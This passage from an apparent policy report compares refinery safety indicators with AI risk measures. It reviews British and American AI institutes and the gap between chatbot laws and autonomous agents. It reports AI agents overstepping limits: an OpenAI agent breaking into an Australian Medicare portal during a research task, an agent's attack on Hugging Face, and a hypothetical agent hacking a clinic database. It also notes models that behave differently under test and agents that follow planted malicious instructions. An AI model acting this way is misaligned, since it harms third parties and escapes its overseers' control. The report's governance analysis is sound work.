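Everyday injuries and explosions also have different immediate causes. A worker who slips on a ladder is close to the hazard, and training or better boots might have prevented the fall. The people in the trailers had no control over the tower and no way to know it was overflowing. In 2004, Texas City staff reported 48,000 observations of one another's behaviour under a programme to discourage unsafe acts. It rarely examined equipment or management, so workers could hold the handrail every day while a gauge went without proper calibration for years.

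The two kinds of safety are still related. The Baker Panel thought most accidents of both kinds ultimately come from flaws in a company's management systems, so a site that is careless about ladders may well be careless about valves. A high injury rate can therefore be a useful warning, but a low one is much less informative, because managers can lower the rate with a campaign about gloves and driving without making the valves any safer. They can also lower it by discouraging reports, and bonuses for low numbers give workers a reason not to report injuries.

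BP had good reason to try to reduce everyday injuries. Driving accounted for 70% of deaths among its employees and contractors worldwide in 2003, and the panel expressly did not criticise the company for trying to reduce them. BP's error was to treat its success in reducing everyday injuries as evidence about its risk of disaster.

### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts failures that have already happened, such as injuries or leaks. A leading indicator measures conditions that people expect to affect future accidents, such as the share of alarms with overdue tests. Safety managers need separate indicators of both kinds for everyday injuries and for disasters. The number of leaks at Texas City was a lagging indicator, but it was far more relevant to explosions than the injury rate, because an explosion of this kind starts with a leak.

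Leading indicators can mislead too. The recorded number of overdue inspections at the Texas City refinery fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,788 in 2004, but leaks rose by 52% in the last two years of that period. At BP's refinery in Cherry Point, Washington, the records showed almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found that many pipe inspections were overdue. An indicator is useful only if the records are accurate and what it measures affects the risk.

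In 2007 the Chemical Safety Board called for an agreed set of process safety indicators. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), an industry body, published definitions that December. According to CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, used them as the basis for a standard it released in April 2010.

The standard, API's *Recommended Practice 754*, sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 count releases of material that hurt people, affect the community, damage property or exceed a set quantity, with the more serious ones in Tier 1. Keim, who testified about the standard for API, said companies calculate a rate for these events by multiplying their number by 200,000 and dividing by hours worked, as they do for injuries. Tier 3 covers challenges to the safety system, such as a tower filled past its safe limit,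 and Tier 4 covers the quality of everyday operation and management, as iFactory's *Process Safety Leading Indicators API RP 754 Tier 1 to 4* describes.

Tier 3 would have been useful at Texas City. The liquid had risen above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups over the previous five years. Operators did not report these deviations, and managers did not look for them in the computer records. But API intends only Tiers 1 and 2 for public reporting, so outsiders mostly see releases that have already happened.

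### How far the oil industry learned

BP had received the same warning before Texas City. After three serious incidents at its complex in Grangemouth, Scotland, in 2000, the company acknowledged to British regulators that injury statistics could "provide a false sense of security", but its refineries kept using them.

The practice continued after the Texas City explosion. The refiners' trade association gave the Tesoro refinery in Anacortes, Washington, its Gold Award for safety in 2006 and 2007. In April 2010 an explosion there killed seven workers. The next month Jordan Barab, a senior OSHA official, criticised the association for awards based "solely on a lack of slips, trips and falls", according to Safety+Health's *A ‘significant and disturbing trend’*.

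Eighteen days after the Anacortes explosion, a blowout on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and caused the largest marine oil spill in American history. BP had hired the rig from Transocean, and managers from both companies were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work. Hours before the blowout, the crew and BP's supervisors misread a pressure test and concluded that the well was sealed. Transocean later told its shareholders that 2010 had been its best year ever for safety by its own statistical measures.

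The two accidents suggest that, five years after Texas City, large companies still treated good injury records as evidence of overall safety. They don't show that a good record makes a disaster more likely, since most sites with good records never have a disaster. They also aren't a fair test of the API standard, which came out that same month and doesn't apply to drilling rigs.

The later evidence is mixed. OSHA inspected Texas City again in 2009 and alleged hundreds of failures to carry out its settlement with BP over the explosion. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* reports that recipients had satisfactorily dealt with 25 of the investigation's 26 recommendations by 2025. The Texas Tribune and the Houston Chronicle counted at least 64 deaths among energy companies' workers and contractors in the decade before the explosion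 and at least 58 in the decade after. That difference could easily be chance. A death count that combines falls with explosions also has the same weakness as the injury rate, because a decade could look good if it happened to pass without a major explosion.

### What an AI company's injury rate would look like

The number of complaints about a chatbot, or the share of its replies that are harmful, resembles an injury rate. These harms are common enough to count and deserve attention for their own sake. But a developer could halve the rate of dangerous replies to suicidal users while its safeguards against helping someone grow a pathogen got worse. The table compares some possible measures.

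| | Lagging indicators | Leading indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday injuries at a refinery | Injury rate | Share of workers with up-to-date training |
| Explosions at a refinery | Leaks | Overdue tests of alarms and valves |
| Present harms from AI | Complaints, harmful replies to real users | Results of tests with simulated distressed users |
| Catastrophic risks from AI | Safeguard failures, escapes from test environments | Dangerous-capability tests, known weaknesses not yet fixed |

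A test of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, measures the size of the hazard, much like checking how much flammable liquid is in the tower. A test of safeguards, such as whether users can get around the model's refusals, is more like checking the emergency valves. A developer needs both results, because a safeguard that was good enough for last year's model may be inadequate for a much more capable one.

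Near misses are the closest equivalent to leaks. The OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face caused no catastrophe, but it revealed more about the risk of losing control than a year of customer complaints could have. Because SB 53's loss-of-control category requires death or injury, it excludes most of the near misses officials could learn from.

An AI regulator could also repeat OSHA's mistake if it chose which companies to inspect by counting complaints. It would mostly inspect the makers of popular chatbots. A developer that used its most capable model only internally would receive no consumer complaints about it, however dangerous the model was.

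### Where the comparison fails

Engineers understood the hazards at Texas City well. They knew that hydrocarbon vapour explodes and that a flare would burn it safely. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar drum at the refinery as unsafe, though it later dropped the citation. BP mainly needed to act on what it had learned from its own staff and studies. AI developers don't have a comparable list of parts to inspect, and without a past AI catastrophe they can't check whether any indicator gives warning of one. Unlike an emergency valve, a model may also detect a test and behave differently in it. Good results on today's dangerous-capability tests could therefore create the same false confidence that BP got from its injury rate.

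The comparison can also make present harms look less informative than they are. A fall from a ladder and an exploding tower rarely have the same immediate cause, but a small AI failure and a large one might. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards weaken over a very long conversation. The chatbot might then encourage a lonely teenager to self-harm, or help a patient terrorist with a weapon. A developer that finds and fixes the weakness because of the first case also reduces the risk of the second. Such a failure is more like a leak than a fall, and work on it would be a good example of the groundwork effect.

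Other present harms have little to do with catastrophe. A developer could fix a biased hiring program with better data and learn almost nothing about whether an AI agent might escape human control. The developer would deserve credit for fairer hiring, but even eliminating the bias completely would not justify inspecting its frontier models less often.

Investigators can tell these cases apart only by finding out why each failure happened. If a model produced a deepfake because its developer never prohibited such images, that is evidence of a bad policy. But if the user got around a prohibition, the deepfake is evidence that the safeguards don't work, and the same trick might also get around the model's refusal to help with weapons. A regulator that only counts deepfakes would miss this difference.

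## How have government AI institutes moved between societal harms and security?

Britain and the United States both announced government institutes to test AI models in November 2023. At first, both institutes could work on present harms as well as catastrophic risks. In 2025, both governments dropped bias from the institutes' work and put more weight on security. This looks more like security crowding out present harms than the reverse. Over the same period, the international AI summits, which had started with catastrophic risk, moved away from it.

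### Britain's four subjects

The British AI Safety Institute grew out of a taskforce that the government set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) promised to keep funding it at the taskforce's 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, if the institute still needed the money. The institute can test a model and publish its findings, but unlike the EU's AI Office, it is not a regulator and has no say over whether the developer releases the model.

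The founding paper listed four subjects for the first tests:

- help that a model could give to criminals or terrorists, for example with chemical weapons
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias and discrimination
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of control, including a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The second subject consists largely of present harms. The government expected these to grow as more people used AI, and planned to study them partly after a model's release, with data on usage and incidents. Early in 2024 the AI Safety Institute hired Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, to lead this work. The institute was still small at the time, with 23 technical researchers and a goal of 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

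### What the new name changed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, the UK technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It would no longer focus on "bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the House of Commons science committee that other schemes in the department would deal with bias. One of these is the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI.

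A scheme that supports outside projects is weaker than the taskforce because it lacks the priority access to models that the leading developers had promised the taskforce.

Kyle also said the institute's work would not change, and told Parliament that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). This is mostly true, since three of the four subjects in the founding paper concerned misuse, safeguards or loss of control. But the fourth was societal effects, and the institute had hired a research director for that subject.

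Kyle kept some present harms in the institute's work alongside catastrophic risks. He gave it a new team on criminal misuse, to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The harms he dropped were mainly unintended ones, such as a hiring program that marks women down.

Much of the other societal research continued. The AI Security Institute still lists "human influence" and "societal resilience" among its research areas, and its website features a study of how chatbots persuade people, published in Science in December 2025. Nearly 77,000 British participants discussed political issues with 19 language models, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The same month, the institute reported that about a third of the British adults it had surveyed had used AI for emotional support or social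 contact in the past year. Anyone who wanted to regulate companion chatbots would find that figure useful.

The persuasion research is also a good example of the groundwork effect. Manipulation was on the 2023 list as a societal harm, but the institute now also lists it under "autonomy", as an ability that could help a model evade control. A team that can measure whether a chatbot changes someone's mind about taxes has most of what it needs to measure whether a model could talk an engineer into giving it more access.

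"Security" still included dangers from the models themselves, as well as hackers and terrorists. Kyle mentioned these dangers in his letter, and in November 2026 the institute warned the prime minister, Andy Burnham, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The institute added that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

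### The American institute drops "safety" too

Even under President Biden, the US AI Safety Institute's best-known testing was about security. The institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and has no power over AI companies. In August 2024 the institute signed voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before and after release. Its first joint tests with the British institute covered biology, hacking and software development.

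Fairness came in mostly through a consortium of outside companies, universities and non-profit groups. In March 2025, two months into President Trump's second term, NIST sent the members a new research agreement. Biometric Update reports that it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the members' objectives. According to B&T, the earlier version had encouraged researchers to find and fix biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, while the new one asked them to reduce "ideological biases". The new agreement also dropped tools for identifying misinformation. Smith (2025), in *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*, objects that the administration was treating a scientific question as a political one. Researchers can indeed measure, whatever their politics, whether a program rejects qualified women more often than qualified men.

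This is a poor example of catastrophic risk displacing present harms, because the document deleted "AI safety", a term used by people worried about losing control of AI, as well as terms used by people worried about discrimination.

In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Under the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI was to make voluntary testing agreements with developers and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons." It was also to assess foreign AI systems and oppose "burdensome" regulation of American technology abroad. The examples do not include loss of control, and an instruction to focus on "demonstrable" risks favours those that are easiest to prove.

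CAISI returned to some of the dropped subjects when it evaluated Chinese models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The second finding is about misinformation, which NIST had just removed from the consortium's agreement. Lutnick had allowed for this kind of work in his statement, under the heading of "malign foreign influence".

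| Subject | Britain, 2023 | Britain since February 2025 | United States since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons and cyberattacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Not among the listed examples |
| Manipulation and misinformation | Yes | Yes | Foreign influence only |
| Bias and discrimination | Yes | No | Not listed |
| Fraud and images of child abuse | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |

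### Fewer published results in 2026

In 2026 the American centre became more important but less stable. More developers agreed to give it access to their models, but it hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement resigned after a few months. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Shortly before, NIST had also removed "safety" from the consortium's name and turned its attention to innovation and adoption (The National, 2026).

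By November the centre had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In October the British government promised its institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

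Secrecy extended beyond the centre's reports to the White House's voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The White House finished the framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit group that had sued for them, The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports.

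Institutes have good reasons to keep some results secret, since a detailed report on how a model helps with a pathogen could help someone make one. But legislators deciding whether to pass a law on frontier AI must then rely more on what developers tell them. A security mandate can therefore improve the government's knowledge of catastrophic risks while making them harder to regulate.

### From Bletchley to Delhi

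Britain held the first summit, the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. Most of its sessions on risk covered subjects related to existential danger. The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion to the agenda but kept safety as a main topic. In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks from their models, and state laws on frontier AI have since made similar promises legally binding. Ten countries and the EU also agreed to link their institutes in an international network.

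The turning point was the February 2025 summit in Paris, which France called the AI Action Summit and organised around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Fortune (2025) reports that neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. The British government complained that the text did not deal adequately with national security. Three days after the summit ended, Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

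India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026 had seven working groups. One dealt with safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, science, economic growth and access to computing power.

The summits in France and India gave less attention to catastrophic risk, but present harms were not the main beneficiary. Most of the time went to investment, jobs and access to the technology, and the Delhi agenda had little more on biased loan decisions than on engineered pandemics. The host also chooses the subjects. France wanted investment in its AI companies, and India wanted poorer countries to have a share of the technology. Burnham plans to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to put human control of AI back on the agenda, with an agreement for leaders to sign in November 2027.

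### Looking for a third case

No other national institute seems to have made the same move as clearly. India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and spread the work among universities and other partners. Their early projects include reducing bias and detecting deepfakes, so India started with societal harms and has largely kept to them. France put its institute under the government's secretariat for defence and national security from the beginning. The international network replaced "safety" in its name with measurement, evaluation and science in December 2025, but that may only be because the word had become unwelcome in Washington.

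It is hard to generalize about institutes from two cases. Both date from early 2025 and come from close allies, so they may not be independent of each other.

### Too few staff, or new leaders?

I think the best argument for the narrower mandates is that a small institute can't do everything, so it should focus on what only governments can do. Britain's founding paper pointed out that this includes tests related to national security, because they depend on very sensitive knowledge. A university can check whether a model ranks CVs unfairly, but it can't compare a model's advice on nerve agents with secret files. The argument is especially strong for an American centre with $10 million a year.

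A need to save staff or money explains the timing badly. The British institute was growing, and it gained a new team on the day it gave up work on bias. The American deletions freed hardly any staff because they changed the work of outside scientists, whom federal law does not let the agency pay under that kind of agreement. Britain also renounced work on freedom of speech, but the institute's founding paper had not listed that subject for testing, so renouncing it sent a message without saving money.

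In the United States the message came from a new president who opposed work on bias. The British case is less clear, because the Labour government had been in office for seven months when it renamed the institute, and there is no public evidence that Washington asked for the change. But the timing is suggestive, and Kyle had reasons at home to sound optimistic. In the Munich speech that announced the new name, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and talked mostly about growth. Politics therefore looks like the better explanation in both countries, though this is much more certain for the United States.

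Critics of the British change disagreed about what was wrong with it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. The AI Now Institute objected to the closer ties with defence and argued that frontier models are themselves a security risk because they are vulnerable to attack. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of a "potentially dangerous narrowing". Security usually implies an enemy, whereas safety also covers accidents, as in aviation. A model that escapes control without anyone's help would be a safety problem but not a security one, so a strict reading of "security" could have excluded one of the worst catastrophic risks, though Britain has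 not read the word that way so far.

Some people who want AI regulated defended the American change. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed it as the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) saw a real shift from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition. MacKenzie was right that the testing would survive, which was far from certain when the institute's staff faced layoffs that February. But the halt to public reports a year later fits Carvao's reading better.

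Why the institutes dropped bias matters more to the question of crowding out than which way they moved. If they had dropped it because the weapons tests needed the same researchers, that would be evidence of a real trade-off between present harms and catastrophic risks, and each side would have reason to resent the other's share. But political leaders seem to have made the choice for other reasons, so a later government could restore the work on bias without taking anyone off the weapons tests, at least in Britain, where funding is growing. Leaders who can narrow a mandate by press release can also remove the parts about catastrophic risk. A draft bill that the House Science Committee (2026) prepared in June would make this harder in the United States by giving the American centre a basis in law. The bill would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

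## Do rules written for chatbots cover autonomous agents?

A statute applies only to what its definitions cover. Most of the companion chatbot laws followed reports of teenagers who had confided in chatbots and then died, and they describe a program that someone talks to. An AI agent may hardly talk to anyone. Once it receives a task, it can spend hours opening websites, running code and sending messages. Agents are therefore a good test of whether laws on present harms leave newer dangers uncovered.

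### What the chatbot laws require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, for instance by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) is narrower. It requires that the system remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain a dialogue about personal matters. Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) uses nearly the same three conditions. Colorado's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) is broader, covering any AI system that is open to the public and primarily simulates human conversation.

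The laws regulate the operator, which is the company that makes the chatbot available to users.

| | California | New York | Oregon | Colorado |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | November 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Who must be told that the chatbot is a machine | Known minors, and anyone it could reasonably mislead | Everyone | Likely minors, and anyone it could reasonably mislead | Everyone |
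| Response to talk of suicide or self-harm | Referral to a crisis service | Referral to a crisis service | Referral, then further help if the user continues | Referral, then escalation if the signs are repeated or severe |
| Special rules for minors | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Who can enforce the law | Injured people | Attorney general | Injured people | Attorney general |

Oregon has the strictest rules for minors. Operators there must try to stop a companion chatbot from using rewards to keep a child talking, or from acting lonely when the child wants to leave. Colorado requires operators to estimate users' ages and prevent responses that simulate emotional dependence. In a letter to Colorado's attorney general, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF, 2026) points out that several states now use the term "emotional dependence" but none has defined it.

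In California and Oregon, an injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Oregon's law relies entirely on these suits because it gives the attorney general no power to enforce it (Miller Nash, *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*). New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), in the version the House passed, set a penalty of $5,000 for each unlawful output, so forty unlawful replies to one teenager could have led to $200,000 in penalties.

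These laws seem to take little official time away from other risks. Colorado's legislative staff expected the chatbot law to require no extra state spending (*HB 26-1263*, 2026). That may be slightly optimistic, because the attorney general chose to write detailed chatbot rules that the law did not require (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). But the office was already writing rules on automated decisions, and it combined the two.

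### Every duty assumes a conversation

All of these duties apply only when a person is talking to the chatbot. The operator must tell the user that the chatbot is a machine, remind them of this during long conversations, and offer a crisis line if they mention suicide. The annual reports in California, Oregon and Colorado count how often operators offered a crisis line.

Suppose someone gives an agent a task at 11 p.m. and goes to bed. By morning the agent might have broken into a hospital's network, and its operator could still have obeyed all four laws. The user was asleep, so the agent could not mislead or upset them, and the hospital never used or spoke to the agent.

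The border between chatbots and agents isn't sharp, because one product can both console a user and run errands. California's SB 243 exempts a business tool only if people use it solely for business purposes such as customer service. While SB 243 was still a bill, the law firm Crowell & Moring argued in *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* that it could reach business assistants that also serve a social purpose. An agent with a friendly manner might therefore count as a companion chatbot. Even then, the law would regulate what the agent told its user, but not what it did to anyone else's computers.

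### An agent that breaks in to finish its task

A hypothetical market research firm in Denver rents an agent built on a frontier model and tells it to collect private clinics' prices. One chain does not publish its prices, so the agent uses a flaw in the chain's website to enter an internal database and copy the price list. Nobody at the firm asked for this or notices it. The chain discovers the intrusion a month later and pays $60,000 to have its systems examined.

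The chatbot laws exempt agents used purely as business tools, so they don't cover the firm's agent. Removing that exemption would not help the clinics. California's SB 243 lets any injured person sue, which might include a company, but only over a breach of the law's own duties, and none of those forbids breaking into a database. The law also expressly preserves an operator's duties under other laws, so complying with it doesn't release a company from them.

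Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions covers technology that processes personal data to help make a decision about an individual. It would not apply to a firm that asks an agent for a price list, because the list contains no personal data and the firm is not making a decision about an individual. If the firm instead asked the agent to find and rank job candidates, the law would apply, and a rejected candidate could ask for an explanation and a human review. So a rule based on how AI is used can cover an agent that does the regulated job, but it would apply to the ranking and not to a break-in that the agent committed while looking for candidates.

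The law may also fit agents poorly where it does apply. FPF notes that the law's scope does not depend on how independently a system acts, although an agent that takes many steps alone gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake. The attorney general has not decided how much a system's output must contribute to a decision before the law applies, according to MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act*. A high threshold would let an employer argue that its agent only did preparatory work for a manager's decision. EPIC, a privacy group, complained in October 2026 that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility for harm.

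Until 2030, the law gives companies a 60-day grace period to fix violations, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. This also assumes an office process that a company can correct, for example by supplying a missing notice, but a company can't undo a break-in.

State frontier laws put their duties on the model's developer, so the research firm has none under them. California could penalise the developer if it had failed to follow its own published safety plan, but the clinics would receive none of the money. Because nobody was hurt, the developer would probably not have to report the break-in as a loss of control.

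### The EU AI Act and open-ended tasks

If the firm did the same work from Berlin, the EU AI Act could apply. The Act's postponed high-risk rules would not help the clinics, because collecting prices is not on the list of high-risk uses. An agent that its provider sells for no particular use is a harder case.

Under the Act, an agent's intended purpose depends on its provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. Suppose a provider advertises an agent that can do "any office work", a customer tells it to fill a vacancy, and the agent decides to score the applicants, which is a high-risk use. "Any office work" may include hiring, in which case the provider should have met all the high-risk requirements before selling the agent. Alternatively, the customer may have changed the agent's purpose, in which case the Act would treat the customer as the provider and make it responsible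 for documenting a system it did not build. The provider could encourage the second reading by forbidding hiring in its terms of use. But the customer only asked for a new employee. The agent chose to score the applicants, while the Act bases an agent's purpose on the provider's documents.

*Ahead of the Curve* (2025), by the think tank The Future Society, concludes that the Act applies to agents, although its drafters did not have them in mind. It proposes dividing the work of compliance among the developer of the model, the company that builds the agent and the customer that uses it. This is sensible because each controls something the others don't. In the clinic case, the developer could train the model not to exploit security flaws, the company that built the agent could block access to unapproved sites, and the research firm, as the customer, could check the agent's log.

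*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), by Nannini and colleagues, is more doubtful about high-risk agents. It argues that an agent whose behaviour drifts in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the Act's high-risk requirements, and it advises providers to start by listing all of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems. A provider could do this for an agent limited to three databases, but for an agent that can open any website, the list of connected systems would have to cover the whole internet.

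In *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt worry more about institutions. They argue that the Act's division of enforcement powers, reliance on industry self-regulation and limited public resources suit conventional AI systems better than agents. If they are right, a better definition of intended purpose would solve only part of the problem.

The Act's general-purpose rules avoid this problem, but the model's developer would probably not have to report a copied price list as a serious incident. The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to property or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. Copied patient records might qualify. The developer must also reduce loss-of-control risks, which could make the break-in less likely, but the rules put no duties on the research firm and give the clinics no compensation.

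### Does ordinary law already reach agents?

Some lawyers think agents need few special rules, because people are already responsible for the tools they use. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), propose judging the people and companies behind an AI system by objective standards, such as whether they took reasonable care. A court would then not have to decide whether the clinics' intruder was a chatbot or an agent, or what its intended purpose was. A standard of reasonable care also can't become outdated the way a technical definition can. California's AB 316, passed in 2025, stops defendants from arguing as a defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

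Computer-crime law may not cover the research firm, even though its agent did what the law forbids people to do. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally applies to someone who *intentionally* enters a computer without authorisation. The firm intended to collect prices, and no prosecutor can charge the agent. The firm would face greater legal risk if it had known about earlier break-ins and let the agent continue. A warning can give a company that knowledge. Amazon had already told the AI company Perplexity to stop when it sued in November 2025 over an agent that shopped on Amazon for Perplexity's users.

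To win a negligence claim, the clinics would have to prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this caused their loss, but not that anyone intended harm. The research firm is the most likely defendant, especially if it gave the agent free access to the internet and never looked at what the agent did. The developer might also be liable if its tests had shown the model breaking into systems to complete tasks. The clinics would need the defendants' records to prove either claim.

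Even with good evidence, the clinics might lose. Courts in many American states don't award damages for negligence when a loss is purely financial, with no injury or physical damage. The $60,000 is such a loss, so the clinics might have to cover it themselves.

Kolt argues in *Governing AI Agents* (2025) that the usual ways of controlling human agents, such as incentives, monitoring and punishment, may work poorly on AI agents, which make decisions nobody can interpret and act at great speed and scale. This raises a more general doubt about relying on liability. Ayres and Balkin could reply that liability is meant to give incentives to the companies, which do respond to lawsuits. But a company can't prevent actions it can't detect, and it may not learn what its agent has done until much later.

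### The Medicare breach

This happened to OpenAI in June 2026. The company was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and messages that the Australian government later tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to obtain non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later explained that the agent had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, and had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached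 patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an email address for public tips, and staff did not see it until the next afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after the email. According to Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (2026), three other government systems may also have been compromised. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

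Responsibility was easier to assign than in the clinic case, because OpenAI had built the model, set the task and run the agent, but few existing rules were of much use. Australia had introduced online safety codes in March to protect children from companion chatbots, among other things, but this agent was not a companion chatbot. The country had no general AI safety law, and in December 2025 its government had chosen to rely mainly on existing, technology-neutral laws.

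California's frontier AI law was in force, and OpenAI has its headquarters there. But the breach injured nobody, so it did not count as a loss of control under the law. Any report under another category would have gone to a California emergency office, not to the Australians whose system had the flaw.

Australian criminal law forbids unauthorised access to restricted data, but the basic offence requires a person to intend the access and know that it is unauthorised, and OpenAI has said that the breach was unintentional. Australia's rules on reporting data breaches also suited the case poorly. They generally require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, which makes sense when the intruder is a criminal who won't report it. In this case, the company behind the intruder knew about the breach at least four weeks before the victim did.

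The technology-neutral view is therefore right that existing law already covered break-ins by agents in part. But criminal law required human intent, and the reporting rules applied to the wrong party. Those assumptions came from decades of dealing with human hackers, not from chatbot laws.

### What Australia proposed

The government ordered a rapid review in September and published its 18 recommendations on 10 November. It accepted all of them but did not release the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, with deadlines, which is weaker than some headlines suggested. These incidents would include cyber incidents caused by agents and "misaligned behaviour", in which an AI system acts against its developer's or user's intentions. The government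 has also announced a new AI safety regulator, according to So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026), and plans to legislate in 2027.

The review also asked for options for a "failure to prevent" offence, which could deal with the problem of intention. Australia has had such an offence for foreign bribery since 2024. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe for its benefit, unless it shows that it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that its managers wanted the bribe. If Australia applied the same idea to agents, a court would consider whether OpenAI had taken adequate steps to contain its agent, and prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that a person meant to enter the portal.

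The government announced major proposals within two months of learning about the breach. This counts somewhat against the theory of focusing events, which suggests that an agent's escape without visible damage will change few votes. However, the government was already planning AI laws for 2027, and The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) also mentions existing concern about data centres. The name Medicare probably helped prompt the response too, since most Australians depend on the scheme. An identical attack on an obscure company might have drawn little notice.

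The case doesn't support the idea that chatbot rules block rules on agents. Australia's codes for companion chatbots did nothing about the breach, but they didn't stop the government from proposing something that might. The narrow American definitions should be similarly unobstructive, because they leave agents outside the chatbot laws without declaring them safe or exempting them from anything else. The Slovenian draft of the EU AI Act would have been much more harmful, because it expressly exempted general-purpose systems.

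A reporting duty alone would have given Australia only a few weeks' more warning. New York requires companies to report an incident within 72 hours of learning about it. If that deadline had applied to OpenAI, and the company learned of the breach on 12 August, it would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the flaw would still have stayed open for eight weeks after the break-in, because nobody at the company noticed what the agent had done until then. Noticing a breach sooner would take a duty to monitor agents while they work, which lawmakers had no reason to include in laws written for chatbots.

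## Can legal tools built for present harms be reused for catastrophic risks?

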